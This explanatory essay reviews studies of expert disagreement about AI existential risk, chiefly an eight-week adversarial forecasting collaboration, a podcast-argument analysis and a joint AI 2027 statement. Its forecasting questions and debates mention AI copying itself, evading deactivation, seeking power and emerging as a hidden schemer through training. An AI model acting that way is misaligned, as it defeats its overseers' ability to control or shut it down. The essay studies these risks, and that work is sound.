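The models also grouped the guests' causal stories. The most common one among pessimists, told by 12 guests, was that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals that leave no room for humans. The most common among optimists, told by 10, was that there is no credible route to superintelligence in the near term. Five argued, as LeCun does, that AI lacks the drives that evolution gave humans. Four took a view close to Franzen's, that a truly intelligent system wouldn't pursue a single destructive goal.

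Koçak and colleagues sum up the debate as "Design versus Emergence". Optimists tend to see AI as an artefact whose behaviour its makers can anticipate and control, while pessimists tend to see it as a process whose abilities and failures no one can fully foresee. This is close to Field's division between tool and agent, but it is about the makers' foresight rather than the AI's goals. An AI could have goals of its own and still be well designed, if its makers knew and had chosen those goals.

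The summary fits the dispute about training well. Nobody writes a goal into a language model, which supports the pessimists, but developers do test the model and retrain it, which supports the optimists. The summary fits other arguments less well. Someone who thinks superintelligence is a long way off may have no opinion about whether its makers could control it. Eight other guests thought the real danger was people misusing AI, which well-designed AI would do nothing to stop. Koçak and colleagues matched up the two sides' stories by hand, so the phrase is their interpretation rather than a measurement from the models.

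### How far to trust the podcast study

Two doctoral students checked the arguments that the models had extracted from 30 of the summaries. They accepted 196 of 200 without reservation and found nothing made up. This is good evidence that the extraction step worked. But language models had also written the summaries, and the students didn't check the later steps, in which the models found the clashes, labelled them and chose the roots. The percentages in the table depend on those later steps.

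Koçak and colleagues had two models identify and label disagreements separately, and a third make the final decision. In 74% of cases on existential risk, both of the first two models found the disagreement that the third settled on, and in those cases the labels matched 85% of the time. That is fairly consistent, but models trained on similar text can make the same mistakes. Some labels are also odd. In a comparison between Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen, the models classed whether arguments for existential risk are testable as a question of current fact.

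The guests are also an unusual sample of experts. Fridman chose them, and the study's comparison of views on existential risk includes the film director Alex Garland, the comedian Duncan Trussell and the broadcaster Tucker Carlson. Some of the arguments date from before ChatGPT, so the models may have compared a remark from 2019 with one from 2025 and counted a change in the technology as a difference of opinion. The study also counts a guest more than once if they drew several conclusions about existential risk. Still, the main finding has some independent support, because the opponents who worked together for eight weeks also differed mainly over forecasts and causes.

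Koçak and colleagues note that the reasons people give in interviews may differ from the reasons they believe. A root divergence is therefore not the same as a crux. For example, LeCun says that progress will be gradual, which seems to conflict with Yampolskiy's argument. To find out whether this is a crux for LeCun, someone would have to ask him whether he would start to worry if progress turned out to be sudden.

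## What happened when opponents worked together for eight weeks?

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how people make predictions, asked 22 people which events would change their minds about AI. Half of them thought AI was very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and half thought the chance was substantial. They debated for eight weeks and estimated how much those events would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reported the results, and the journal Risk Analysis later published a version as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025).

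The institute defined existential catastrophe narrowly, as either human extinction or a collapse that keeps the world economy below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million for at least a million years. This definition excludes a future in which billions of people live under the permanent control of AI, though Carlsmith would very probably call that a catastrophe.

### The participants and their work

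The 11 sceptics had all put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 below 1% in a tournament the institute ran in 2022. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The organisers chose people who had given good reasons and worked well with others. For the concerned group, they wanted 11 people likely to put the risk above 10%. They began with names suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, then looked more widely among AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI.

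Participants earned an hourly wage for up to ten hours a week. The median sceptic worked 80 hours, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant. The sceptics had extra reading about the dangers of AI, some of it recommended by Open Philanthropy, and most of them attended three question sessions with experts on the risks. They also chose to spend longer on their forecasts.

Most of the debate took place on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other side. The two summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes, which here meant events, nearly all by 2030, that would change their forecasts for 2100. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas. The institute turned the most promising into 33 questions that people answered in about ten minutes each, and four that they worked on for about an hour.

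### How far anyone moved

The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Each median moved by about a fifth, so the concerned median went from 250 times the sceptical one to roughly 170 times. The two groups never overlapped. At the end, the most worried sceptic was at 2% and the least worried concerned participant was at 2.4%.

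Much of the movement on the concerned side had little to do with the sceptics' arguments. Six of the 11 lowered their forecasts and nobody raised one. GPT-4 had come out just before the study began, and three of the six cited the attention that politicians and the public had started paying to AI risk, or the regulation they now expected. Those three accounted for 38 of the 55 percentage points that the group's forecasts lost in total. The same person held the median forecast at the beginning and the end, and lowered it from 25% to 20% because people were taking the risk more seriously than expected.

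Another participant lowered their forecast from 65% to 55% after the discussions drew attention to futures in which AI takes over but people don't immediately die out. The forecast fell only because the study's narrow definition didn't count those futures, so the change doesn't mean the participant had become more hopeful about AI.

Five sceptics raised their forecasts and four lowered them. A sixth increase only corrected a typing error. One sceptic went from 0.4% to 1.1%, partly out of worry about a period when AI would be gaining control over people but would not yet be clearly superior to them. Another became more worried about instrumental convergence but lowered their forecast overall, because they decided that regulation might make AI stagnate.

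Misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the disagreement. In a final survey, participants gave the best arguments for each side, and the two groups' lists largely matched. The sceptics could explain why alignment might be hard and why companies might be careless, and the concerned could explain why killing everyone would be difficult. A reader commenting on *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* did notice that the sceptics' summary of the concerned group's case left out that group's argument that survival requires many things to go right. Still, these sceptics had 80 hours, whereas Field's participants read a warning for about five minutes. The result is fairly strong evidence that people can know the main arguments and remain unconvinced.

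### How to score a crux

Rosenberg and colleagues scored each question in two ways. The first score, the value of information, measures how much a person expects the answer to improve their own forecast. Suppose Nadia puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 30% chance that, by 2030, evaluators will find that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown. If they do, she will raise her estimate to 34%, and if they don't, she will lower it to 14%. These figures are consistent with her current estimate, because 0.3 × 34% + 0.7 × 14% = 20%.

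The calculation uses the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to whatever happened. A perfect forecast scores 0 and worse ones score below it. With logarithms to base 10, Nadia's 20% would score −0.70 if the catastrophe happened and −0.10 if it didn't, so she expects −0.217 on average. Write *U* for the catastrophe and *C* for the crux. The value of information is then

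P(*C*) × D[P(*U* | *C*), P(*U*)] + P(not *C*) × D[P(*U* | not *C*), P(*U*)],

where D[*q*, *p*] = *q* log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)) is the expected gain from replacing an old forecast *p* with a better-informed one *q*. For Nadia this is 0.3 × 0.0232 + 0.7 × 0.0053, or about 0.011.

Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would be worth 0.217 to her, so her question is worth about 5% of the maximum. Its answer would still move her forecast by 8.4 percentage points on average. The score makes such questions look small because halving a shift cuts its value to about a quarter.

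The answer to a question about a dramatic event may not change a forecaster's estimate of existential risk. In *adversarial-collab*, the Forecasting Research Institute's public copy of the study's data, a sceptic with the alias Eve put that risk at 3%. She gave a 15% chance both that AI would feature in most of the costliest cyberattacks by 2030 and that a cyberattack would have killed or injured at least a hundred people by then. Her estimate of existential risk would have been 3% whether or not this happened.

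The other score, the value of discrimination, measures how much closer two people expect to be once they know the answer. If their forecasts are *a* and *b*, their disagreement is

(*a* − *b*) × log[(*a*/(1 − *a*)) ÷ (*b*/(1 − *b*))].

The disagreement between two forecasters is the sum of what each would gain, in logarithmic score, by adopting the other's forecast if the other were right. A question's value of discrimination is their disagreement now minus their expected disagreement after they learn the answer. It is positive if their forecasts are expected to converge and negative if they are expected to move further apart.

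### What would change each side's mind

The table gives the median forecasts for some of the questions that mattered most. "Risk" is the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk if yes / if no | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: risk if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% / 32% | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
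| Experts agree on a solution to alignment in principle | 5% | 2% / 24% | 5% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| Two major powers fight a declared war for a year | 11.5% | 40% / 19% | 2% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade deactivation | 25% | 25% / 23% | 1% | 1.0% / 0.10% |
| Superforecasters' median risk estimate reaches 5% | 30% | 28% / 17% | 5% | 1.0% / 0.02% |
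| Superforecasters become over 90% sure that technology able to kill everyone will exist by 2100 | 40% | 25% / 25% | 20% | 0.75% / 0.19% |
| Developers try to disable a costly AI after it seeks power | 30% | 30% / 18% | 5% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| An AI swings an election on its own initiative | 2% | 20% / 21% | 0.3% | 1.0% / 0.10% |

Each figure is a separate median, so the figures in a row needn't fit together as Nadia's do. Participants gave only the risk if the event happened, and Rosenberg and colleagues calculated the other figure from their answers.

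The concerned group cared most about alignment research. An agreed solution would lower its median member's estimate of the risk to 2%, but it would make no difference to the median sceptic. Sceptics cared more about lethal technologies, because many thought that killing everyone would be too difficult. They also cared more about real cases of AI seeking power, because many doubted that it would do so by default. Among the questions about events by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. A change of mind by someone whose judgement you trust may mean that new evidence has turned up, so this needn't be simple deference.

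Evaluations of dangerous capabilities mattered to both sides. If evaluators found that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and evade deactivation, the median sceptic would become ten times as worried. Some of the concerned would also become more worried, because dangerous AI had arrived early, while others would be reassured that the tests had caught it. Most of the concerned would be a little less worried if evaluators hadn't found these abilities by the end of 2030.

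Six questions had no value for the median member of either group. They included whether the American economy would grow by 4% a year, whether AI would write popular apps and academic review articles by itself, and whether the government would require testing before release. Another was whether researchers would publish four examples of AI showing instrumental convergence. Both sides considered instrumental convergence important, but one concerned participant thought such examples would be easy to produce, so the question may have scored zero because of its wording.

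The sceptics expected more of AI in mathematics than the concerned group did. They gave a 20% chance that it would solve one of a list of famous open problems by 2030, compared with the concerned group's 10%. The only question about a later date was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. The concerned group's median was 43% and the sceptics' was 2%, and every concerned participant gave a higher figure than every sceptic. Of the 22 participants, ten said such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight said it would make it less likely, and four said it would make no difference.

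### Why one good crux closes so little of the gap

The institute could pair one sceptic with one concerned participant in 121 ways. For 49 of these pairs, the question about evaluators would reduce disagreement more than any other question. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with the pair in the middle of the ranking, whom they call Blake and Yael.

| | Risk now | Chance that evaluators find the abilities | Risk if they do | Risk if they don't |
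|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake (sceptic) | 0.20% | 15% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael (concerned) | 22.9% | 31.5% | 30.5% | 19.4% |

Blake and Yael are 22.7 percentage points apart. They would be about 30.3 points apart if evaluators found the abilities and 19.2 if they didn't. To combine Blake's 15% with Yael's 31.5%, Rosenberg and colleagues take the geometric mean of the odds, which gives 22%. On their logarithmic scale, the expected disagreement then falls by 5.35%. They translate this into 1.2 of the 22.7 points. (Simply averaging 30.3 and 19.2 with those weights gives a fall of about 1.0 point. The figure of 1.2 seems to be 5.35% of 22.7.)

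If evaluators found the abilities, Blake and Yael would end up further apart, because Yael's concern would rise much more than Blake's. The gap should still narrow on average, because evaluators are more likely to find nothing, which would make Yael slightly less concerned.

The organisers admit that better questions may exist, but arithmetic also makes it hard for any question to narrow the gap much. A consistent forecaster can't expect the answer to raise or lower their forecast on average. Yael's forecasts of 30.5% with the finding and 19.4% without it, weighted by her own 31.5% chance of the finding, average out at the 22.9% she started with. The expected gap between her and Blake narrows because they disagree about how likely the finding is. If Blake had agreed with her about that chance, the expected gap in percentage points would have stayed practically the same.

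A question is decisive only if two people agree about what each answer would mean but disagree greatly about which answer to expect. In a hypothetical example from Rosenberg and colleagues, Alice puts the risk of extinction at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%, but both would put it at 90% if AI transformed economic growth by 2030 and at less than 1% if it didn't. Alice thinks there is a 1% chance of such growth and Bob thinks there is a 44% chance, so learning the answer would remove nearly all their disagreement.

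The real groups did differ this much about the evaluators, with estimates of 1% and 25%. But if evaluators found nothing, the median concerned participant would still put the risk at about 23%, presumably because dangerous abilities could still appear in the seventy years after the first seven. Low starting estimates also limit how far sceptics can expect to move. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 0.5% chance to any discovery that would raise their estimate to 20%. As the organisers point out, if a single question could close most of a large gap, the two sides would probably disagree less already.

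The answers to some questions would probably widen the gap. Riley, who was concerned, put the risk at 30%, and Claire, a sceptic, put it at one in a billion. Riley would lower that estimate to 15% if three of the five named alignment researchers halved theirs by 2030, and raise it to about 34% if they didn't. Claire's estimate wouldn't change in either case. Both thought the halving was unlikely, so the expected gap between their estimates grows from 30 percentage points to about 33.

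### Looking further ahead

At a participant's suggestion, the institute also asked about the next thousand years. "Powerful AI" here means AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. "Severe harm" means that AI or its misuse causes extinction, halves the population or pushes average well-being below 4 out of 10.

| Median forecast | Concerned | Sceptics |
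|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Severe harm before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Severe harm between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Severe harm between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Severe harm at any time in the thousand years | 40% | 30% |
| AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

(These are again separate medians, which is why the sceptics' three periods add up to more than 30%.)

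The sceptics therefore agreed that AI would become very capable, but they thought it would take much longer to become dominant, and three of the 11 expected that it never would. Some said that a long tail of important tasks would still need people, as happened with self-driving cars. Others thought that physical skills would lag behind mental ones, or that people would build powerful AI but not use it widely. The median sceptic gave that last outcome a 20% chance by 2100, compared with 4% for the concerned. Some participants also thought that AI displacing humans wouldn't necessarily be bad.

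Both groups worried about the long run, but they agreed less than their similar totals of 40% and 30% suggest, because "severe harm" covers very different events. The median concerned participant put the chance that AI would intentionally cause human extinction by 2100 at 12%, while the median sceptic put it at 0.02%. Sceptics gave a higher probability than the concerned group did, 4% against 2%, to people misusing AI in a way that made life much worse.

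### How much of this is about AI's goals?

Rosenberg and colleagues trace the long-term disagreement mainly to four expectations:

- how long it will take for AI to far surpass humans in every relevant domain
- how often AI will develop goals that might lead to human extinction
- whether killing everyone will remain difficult even for advanced AI
- how well society will respond to the dangers.

Only the expectation about goals concerns AI's attitude toward humans. The speed of progress affects when a dangerous system could exist. The difficulty of killing everyone affects whether it could succeed, and society's response affects whether people would correct it in time. The organisers drew this list from the forecasts and written arguments, but didn't measure how much of the gap each item explains.

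Even the debate about goals was partly about whether an AI's indifference to people would be fatal to them. A sceptic called Gus suggested that an AI might not care about people at all and might be just as happy doing pure mathematics. Blake pointed out that people kill the cockroaches in their homes but don't try to hunt down every cockroach on Earth. Xander, from the concerned group, asked why a superintelligence would leave people in control of resources it could use. All three could be describing an indifferent AI. The danger it would pose depends on how much it would want and how easily it could take it.

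Other exchanges did concern what training puts into a system. One sceptic expected AI to have at least partly human values because it would learn from human data and inherit a good deal from earlier AIs. Stella, a concerned participant, replied that a system can copy human behaviour without copying the thinking behind it, just as a person can predict what an animal will do without thinking like the animal. The port AI that behaves well in training for unknown reasons presents the same problem.

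The institute also asked for the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median sceptic said 1%, ten times the sceptics' figure for existential catastrophe, so their doubts about that seem to rest partly on the difficulty of killing everyone. But the median concerned participant said 32%, so the two groups still disagreed widely about an outcome that didn't require everyone to die.

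### How far the results can be trusted

The organisers chose the participants because they disagreed, so the size of the gap doesn't measure how divided experts are in general. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters and only two were domain experts, so the study is a poor guide to why LeCun disagrees with Hinton. The concerned participants came through Open Philanthropy and the wider effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. People in one community read the same essays and talk to each other, so their 11 forecasts may reflect far fewer than 11 independent opinions.

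The sceptics worked long hours and read the other side's best material without changing their views, which is good evidence that more exposure wouldn't have persuaded them. The concerned group spent less than half as long and had no matching reading list, so nobody knows whether they would have changed their views more with the same preparation.

Forecasts about what would change one's mind may also be unreliable. The concerned participants estimated the chance of existential catastrophe if AI caused a disaster by 2030, followed within three years by a much larger one. Their median forecast was 37% when they had ten minutes and 17% when they had an hour. The latter is lower than their forecast without any disaster. One participant said 90% and another said 6%. Members of this group also often said that particular new policies would hardly affect their forecasts, but news about policy was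 the most common reason they gave for changing those forecasts during the study.

The question rankings are also uncertain. Rosenberg and colleagues drew new groups of 11 at random from the original participants, allowing repeats, to see how much the order depended on who took part. A few of the top questions kept their places, but the order of most of the sceptics' questions was largely due to chance.

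### Do opponents in other fields change their minds?

In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) questioned 29 scholars who had taken part in 13 adversarial collaborations, mostly in psychology and economics. (Philip Tetlock also worked on the AI study.) About 34% said that they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24% said nobody had, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. No scholar said the results had favoured the other side, but five complained that their opponent hadn't changed enough.

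By this standard, the AI participants weren't unusually stubborn. Half of them finished closer to the other side than they had started, though often only slightly and for reasons unrelated to the debate. The 34% may also be too high for adversarial collaborations in general, because everyone who replied had finished or nearly finished their projects, so abandoned projects weren't represented.

A bigger difference is that the scholars had new data to argue about. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues describe adversarial collaboration as a method in which opposing scientists jointly design decisive tests. For example, Bowes and colleagues (2025), in *An Adversarial Collaboration on the Rigidity-of-the-Right, Rigidity-of-Extremes, or Symmetry*, used two studies with 6,181 participants to test rival theories about whether political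 views affect how readily people respond to evidence. Even then, the results may not be decisive. That paper's subtitle is "The Answer Depends on the Question", and the neutral arbiters whom Isch and colleagues questioned said both sides usually turned out to be partly right.

Tests that every side accepts can also miss the main disagreement. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, from a collaboration between proponents of rival theories of consciousness, warns that an experiment for which every theory can make a prediction may test only a peripheral part of some of them. The AI study had a similar problem, because its participants could agree on questions that would be answered by 2030, but much of their disagreement was about what would happen decades later. During the eight weeks, the news seems to have influenced the concerned participants more than the other side's arguments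 did.

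## Do the two sides reason differently about the future?

Both groups in the eight-week study accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but disagreed about which claims are extraordinary. The sceptics thought the extraordinary claim was that AI would wipe out a species that has survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned thought it was that people would survive alongside something smarter than themselves. Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that many of the disagreements were really about how to predict unusual events of any kind.

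The sceptics tended to start from how slowly the world usually changes. One of them, Ash, argued in 2023 that any new technology in wide use by 2030 should already have a consumer market, and therefore ruled out robots that could do human tasks by then. The concerned tended to start from what happened to other species when humans arrived, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents.

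### What should people compare AI with?

Forecasters often begin with a comparison class, a set of past cases that seem similar to the one they are forecasting. If something happened in *s* out of *n* past cases, a simple starting estimate of the chance that it will happen next time is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The 1 added to *s* keeps the estimate above zero even if the thing has never happened before.

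The table applies this formula to four classes. The counts of technologies and mammals are made up. The first row assumes humanity is 300,000 years old and divides that time into 77-year periods, the length of time from 2023 to 2100. The last two estimates are halved to allow for a 50% chance that by 2100 AI will be as far ahead of people as people were of other mammals.

| Comparison class | Cases | Extinctions | Starting estimate |
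|---|---|---|---|
| 77-year periods of human existence | 3,896 | 0 | 0.03% |
| Major new technologies | 100 | 0 | 1% |
| All mammal species after humans arrived | 100 | 5 | 3% |
| Large mammal species after humans arrived | 100 | 70 | 35% |

The highest estimate is more than a thousand times the lowest, and none is based on information about how AI works. The estimates also depend on how many cases are counted within a class. Counting 1,000 technologies instead of 100 lowers the second estimate to 0.1%. One concerned participant in the study lowered their forecast after learning more about how often other species went extinct once humans existed.

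A comparison is a good guide to AI if AI shares the features that produced the earlier outcome. Past technologies had no plans of their own, so their record is a good guide only if AI remains a tool rather than becoming an agent. The large mammals did face a more intelligent species with its own aims, but they hadn't designed it, trained it or tested it for faults. Each comparison seems apt mainly to people who already hold the view of AI that it supports. Evidence about whether AI pursues aims nobody gave it, and whether its makers can correct it, would help people choose between the comparisons, but they would need the same evidence to judge whether AI would be benign without making any comparison.

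Many large mammals took centuries or longer to die out, which fits the sceptics' expectation that most of the danger comes after 2100. The concerned can answer that an AI would work much faster than people hunting with spears.

Koçak and colleagues found a similar dispute in podcast arguments about work. Some guests expected AI to resemble earlier technologies, which destroyed many jobs but created many more, while others thought those examples didn't apply.

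Wesley, a concerned participant, wrote that nobody should start out extremely confident, because different classes give such different answers. In the table, for example, someone who gives equal weight to the first and last rows starts at about 17%. To start at 0.12%, the sceptics' final median, they would have to give the large mammals a weight of only 0.3%. It's hard to see how anyone could be that sure a comparison is irrelevant. But a sceptic could give the mammals more weight and reduce the 35% instead, since people get to design AI and 2100 is fairly soon.

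### How far should anyone trust a long argument?

The sceptics also distrusted the theory behind the concerned group's forecasts. Blake told Wesley that "reality usually overwhelms theory" unless the theory has a firm basis in something like mathematics. Gus was very wary of thought experiments because he had discussed so many at college. Three sceptics said they disagreed with the other side mainly because extinction would require a long chain of things to go wrong. Like Soares before them, many in the concerned group instead counted the things that must go right for people to survive.

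Wesley disagreed that the argument was long. He said people are trying to build something powerful enough to kill everyone, seem to be making progress, and don't know how to control what it would want. This is easy to follow, but it leaves out why an AI with uncontrolled wants would probably want something fatal to people. Most of the debate about instrumental convergence is about that step.

The concerned also argued that past cases are of little use for an unprecedented event, so people have to reason from what they know about AI. That is a good reason to consider theoretical arguments, but it doesn't make them reliable. Perhaps nobody can forecast such an event well. Rosenberg and colleagues say there is no evidence that anyone can forecast technological change decades ahead. But they cite research by Tetlock and others in which experts forecasting some kinds of political question 25 years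 ahead did better than simple extrapolation from past rates, though much worse than when they forecast two years ahead or less. So experts can sometimes improve on precedent, but the research doesn't show that they do so by using arguments with many steps.

The sceptics relied on theory too. They forecast that powerful AI would take centuries to displace humans as the main force shaping the future. Precedent alone couldn't support that forecast, because no earlier technology shows how long such a change would take. The two groups seem to differ in how much they trust theory.

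### Special pleading, or the burden of proof?

One reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study questioned whether this was a difference in worldview. The reader wrote that if the concerned group trusts long arguments only when they are about the danger of AI, that may be special pleading for an idea they are attached to.

Another reader suggested that the burden of proof explains the difference. Nobody has ever built a superintelligence, a technology that could kill everyone, or supply chains that run without people. A sceptic only has to point to this record, whereas anyone who expects a break with it has to explain how that would happen. On this view, the concerned use long arguments because their position requires them.

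A superforecaster who had not taken part in the study replied that this was probably right but didn't help the concerned side much, because long, complex arguments about the future are usually wrong. He added that if careful people spend many hours on an argument and still aren't persuaded, its supporters should trust it less.

Others objected that the institute had chosen these superforecasters because they were sceptical, and that their skill was in shorter-term questions, which were open for an average of 214 days in one large forecasting competition. But superforecasters had also remained mostly unpersuaded in the institute's 2022 tournament, which hadn't selected them for scepticism. Together, the two studies are fair evidence that the arguments rarely persuade superforecasters, but weaker evidence that the arguments are wrong.

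An experiment could help separate these explanations. Researchers could give both groups equally long arguments about pandemics, the economy and AI, some alarming and some reassuring. If the concerned trust theory more, they should be easier to persuade than the sceptics on every subject, including by long arguments that AI will be safe. If they are engaged in special pleading, they should be persuaded mainly by arguments that AI is dangerous. If the burden of proof explains the difference, the groups should swap styles where precedent favours the concerned, with the sceptics making the long arguments. Researchers would need subjects that both groups know equally well, because people may reasonably trust an argument more in their own field.

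Nobody has run this experiment, though Rosenberg and colleagues list part of it as future work. They also want to know whether people who trust theoretical arguments make more accurate forecasts. In *Stripped of all AI-centred argumentation, the reply is left mostly empty*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, the institute's chief executive writes that superforecasters and domain experts have so far been "relatively aligned" on the risks of AI helping people make biological weapons or launch cyberattacks. So the two groups may disagree most about the dangers from AI for which there is least evidence.

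### Opponents with the same short-term forecasts

In July 2025, a few people from opposing camps spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. That November they published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Narayanan and Kapoor signed for the view that AI is a normal technology. Lifland signed with Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, his co-authors on *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and rapidly becomes superintelligent. Nicholas Carlini, who had brought the group together, wrote the first draft.

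The two sides agree that AI will be a normal technology until somebody builds "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, but faster and more cheaply. Until then, they expect AI to work mostly as a tool and to spread gradually. They think it could beat human experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028, yet at the end of 2029 still sometimes fail to book a flight to Paris. They also expected that in early 2029 most people would still have jobs and AI would not be able to make scientific discoveries independently. AI's mathematical discoveries in 2026 suggest that both sides were too cautious about independent scientific discovery.

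Both camps think alignment is unsolved and expect AIs to remain misaligned in ways that tests often miss. Both want people to treat every AI as possibly misaligned and not let today's AI control critical systems on its own. As in their earlier exchange, they disagree about strong AGI, because Lifland and his colleagues expect controls other than alignment to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman.

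The two sides also disagree about how strong AGI would be developed. Narayanan and Kapoor think it can't be built in a laboratory alone, because AI will have to learn from real-world use, which takes time. They expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years. Lifland and his colleagues expect AI progress to accelerate dramatically once AI fully automates AI research. Their median dates for strong AGI were 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2033 for Larsen and 2035 for Lifland.

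Narayanan and Kapoor say their view will have failed or stopped being useful if someone develops and deploys strong AGI within a decade. They also say their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI builds a better one. Their view might still hold if strong AGI develops slowly.

*AI 2027* names no equally clear test. Its authors do respond to evidence, since they had moved their median dates two to four years later after seven months of events and improvements to their model. If those dates passed without strong AGI, their timelines would look wrong, but they could still believe that it would be dangerous whenever it arrived. Their view would face a sharper test if AI fully automated AI research and progress did not accelerate dramatically. One reader of the statement asked both camps what evidence in the next two or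 three years would change their minds. The authors promised to keep working on measurements that would show which future is coming.

The joint statement and the questions about 2030 in the eight-week study both suggest that correct short-term forecasts may be little help in deciding whose long-term view to trust.

### RAND's way around the dispute

In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, a paper from the American research organisation RAND, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) want to turn polarised debates into practical plans. They argue that to benefit from AI, humanity needs a way of living with it that leaves people with real control over their lives, and enough stability between rival powers to build that way of living. Yuan (2026), who introduces a Chinese translation of the paper, describes one camp that insists on rapid progress and another that sees AI as an existential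 threat. Yuan also highlights the paper's claim that the United States and China both want to avoid futures in which they can no longer decide their own fate.

The two camps in this account don't exactly match the sceptics and the concerned. A person who fears extinction can still want rapid progress, for example because they fear that a rival will develop advanced AI first. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026), a guide for the American broadcaster NPR, describes a range of competing voices rather than two sides.

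Predd and colleagues look for what both camps need, so they don't have to settle whose forecast is right. RAND's *On the Geopolitics of AGI* gives a reason for planning this way. It treats AI that matches or exceeds human abilities as a credible possibility, because a country that assumed otherwise would be "intellectually bankrupt" on the day such AI arrived. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) similarly holds that uncertainty doesn't excuse policymakers from taking precautions.

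Who has the burden of proof depends on whether the question is what to predict or what to prepare for. A port's weather forecaster needs good evidence before predicting the worst storm in a century, but the engineer who builds the sea wall can plan for that storm without expecting it this year. Similarly, a sceptic who puts the risk at 1% might support many of the precautions a concerned expert wants. Some sceptics in the eight-week study considered 1% a high risk.

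People can agree on what they need and still disagree about how to get it. One government might think it will keep control of its future by building AI before its rivals, and another by stopping everyone from building it. Agreeing on definitions may not help much either. RAND's *Framing the Challenge* aims to move past disagreements over definitions, but these made up only 4% of the root disagreements about existential risk in the podcast study.

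### Friends, careers and money

The value-of-information scores from the eight-week study show that each group would learn little from the other side's changes of mind. News that superforecasters had become much more worried scored 1.15% of the maximum for the median sceptic and 0.43% for the median concerned participant. News that leading alignment researchers had become much less worried scored 2.43% for the concerned and zero for the sceptics.

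Even if people treat a change of mind as a sign of new evidence, each side expects to learn more when the people changing their minds already reason as it does. If the two sides disagreed only about facts, each should also expect to learn something when well-informed opponents change their minds.

Personality might also play a part. The sceptics spent longer on each question and met more deadlines, so the organisers wondered whether the sceptics were more conscientious. Some early reviewers guessed that the concerned were more open to new experiences. This is thin evidence, since most of the sceptics were superforecasters with a lot of practice at this kind of work.

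People on each side also suspect the other of ulterior motives. The superforecaster who commented on the study suggested AI safety researchers may be biased because, if they are right, they are among the most important people in history. He thought superforecasters had little to lose by admitting a mistake. But someone known for sceptical forecasts may be reluctant to abandon them, and a ban would damage the careers of researchers who build AI.

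Several kinds of critics are suspicious of the companies. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that the promise of imminent AGI is "tilting the scales" in debates about AI's effects on society. When Amodei called for a slower pace, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel responded within days with *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* (2026), an analysis of self-deception and group interest.

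Such explanations may be correct about people without showing whether their arguments are right. If a port pays an inspector for every fault he finds and he reports a crack in a crane, his pay is a good reason to have someone else check, but it doesn't affect whether the crane is cracked. Personal sacrifice doesn't prove an argument right either. Coxon gave up his job at Anthropic, which suggests that he meant what he wrote, but he could still be wrong about AI.

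Experts' motives matter most when people have to rely on testimony. A reader who can't judge whether training produces schemers has good reason to ask what an expert gains by saying that it does or doesn't.

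## Have events since 2022 favoured either side?

Readers who can't judge the experts' arguments can still check how earlier predictions turned out. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and specialists made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. All the sceptics in the eight-week study had taken part in the tournament. Many of its 172 questions were about distant dates, but 38 had answers by mid-2025.

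### How the 2022 forecasts turned out

AI improved faster than either group expected. The table, based on the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
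| AI's score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

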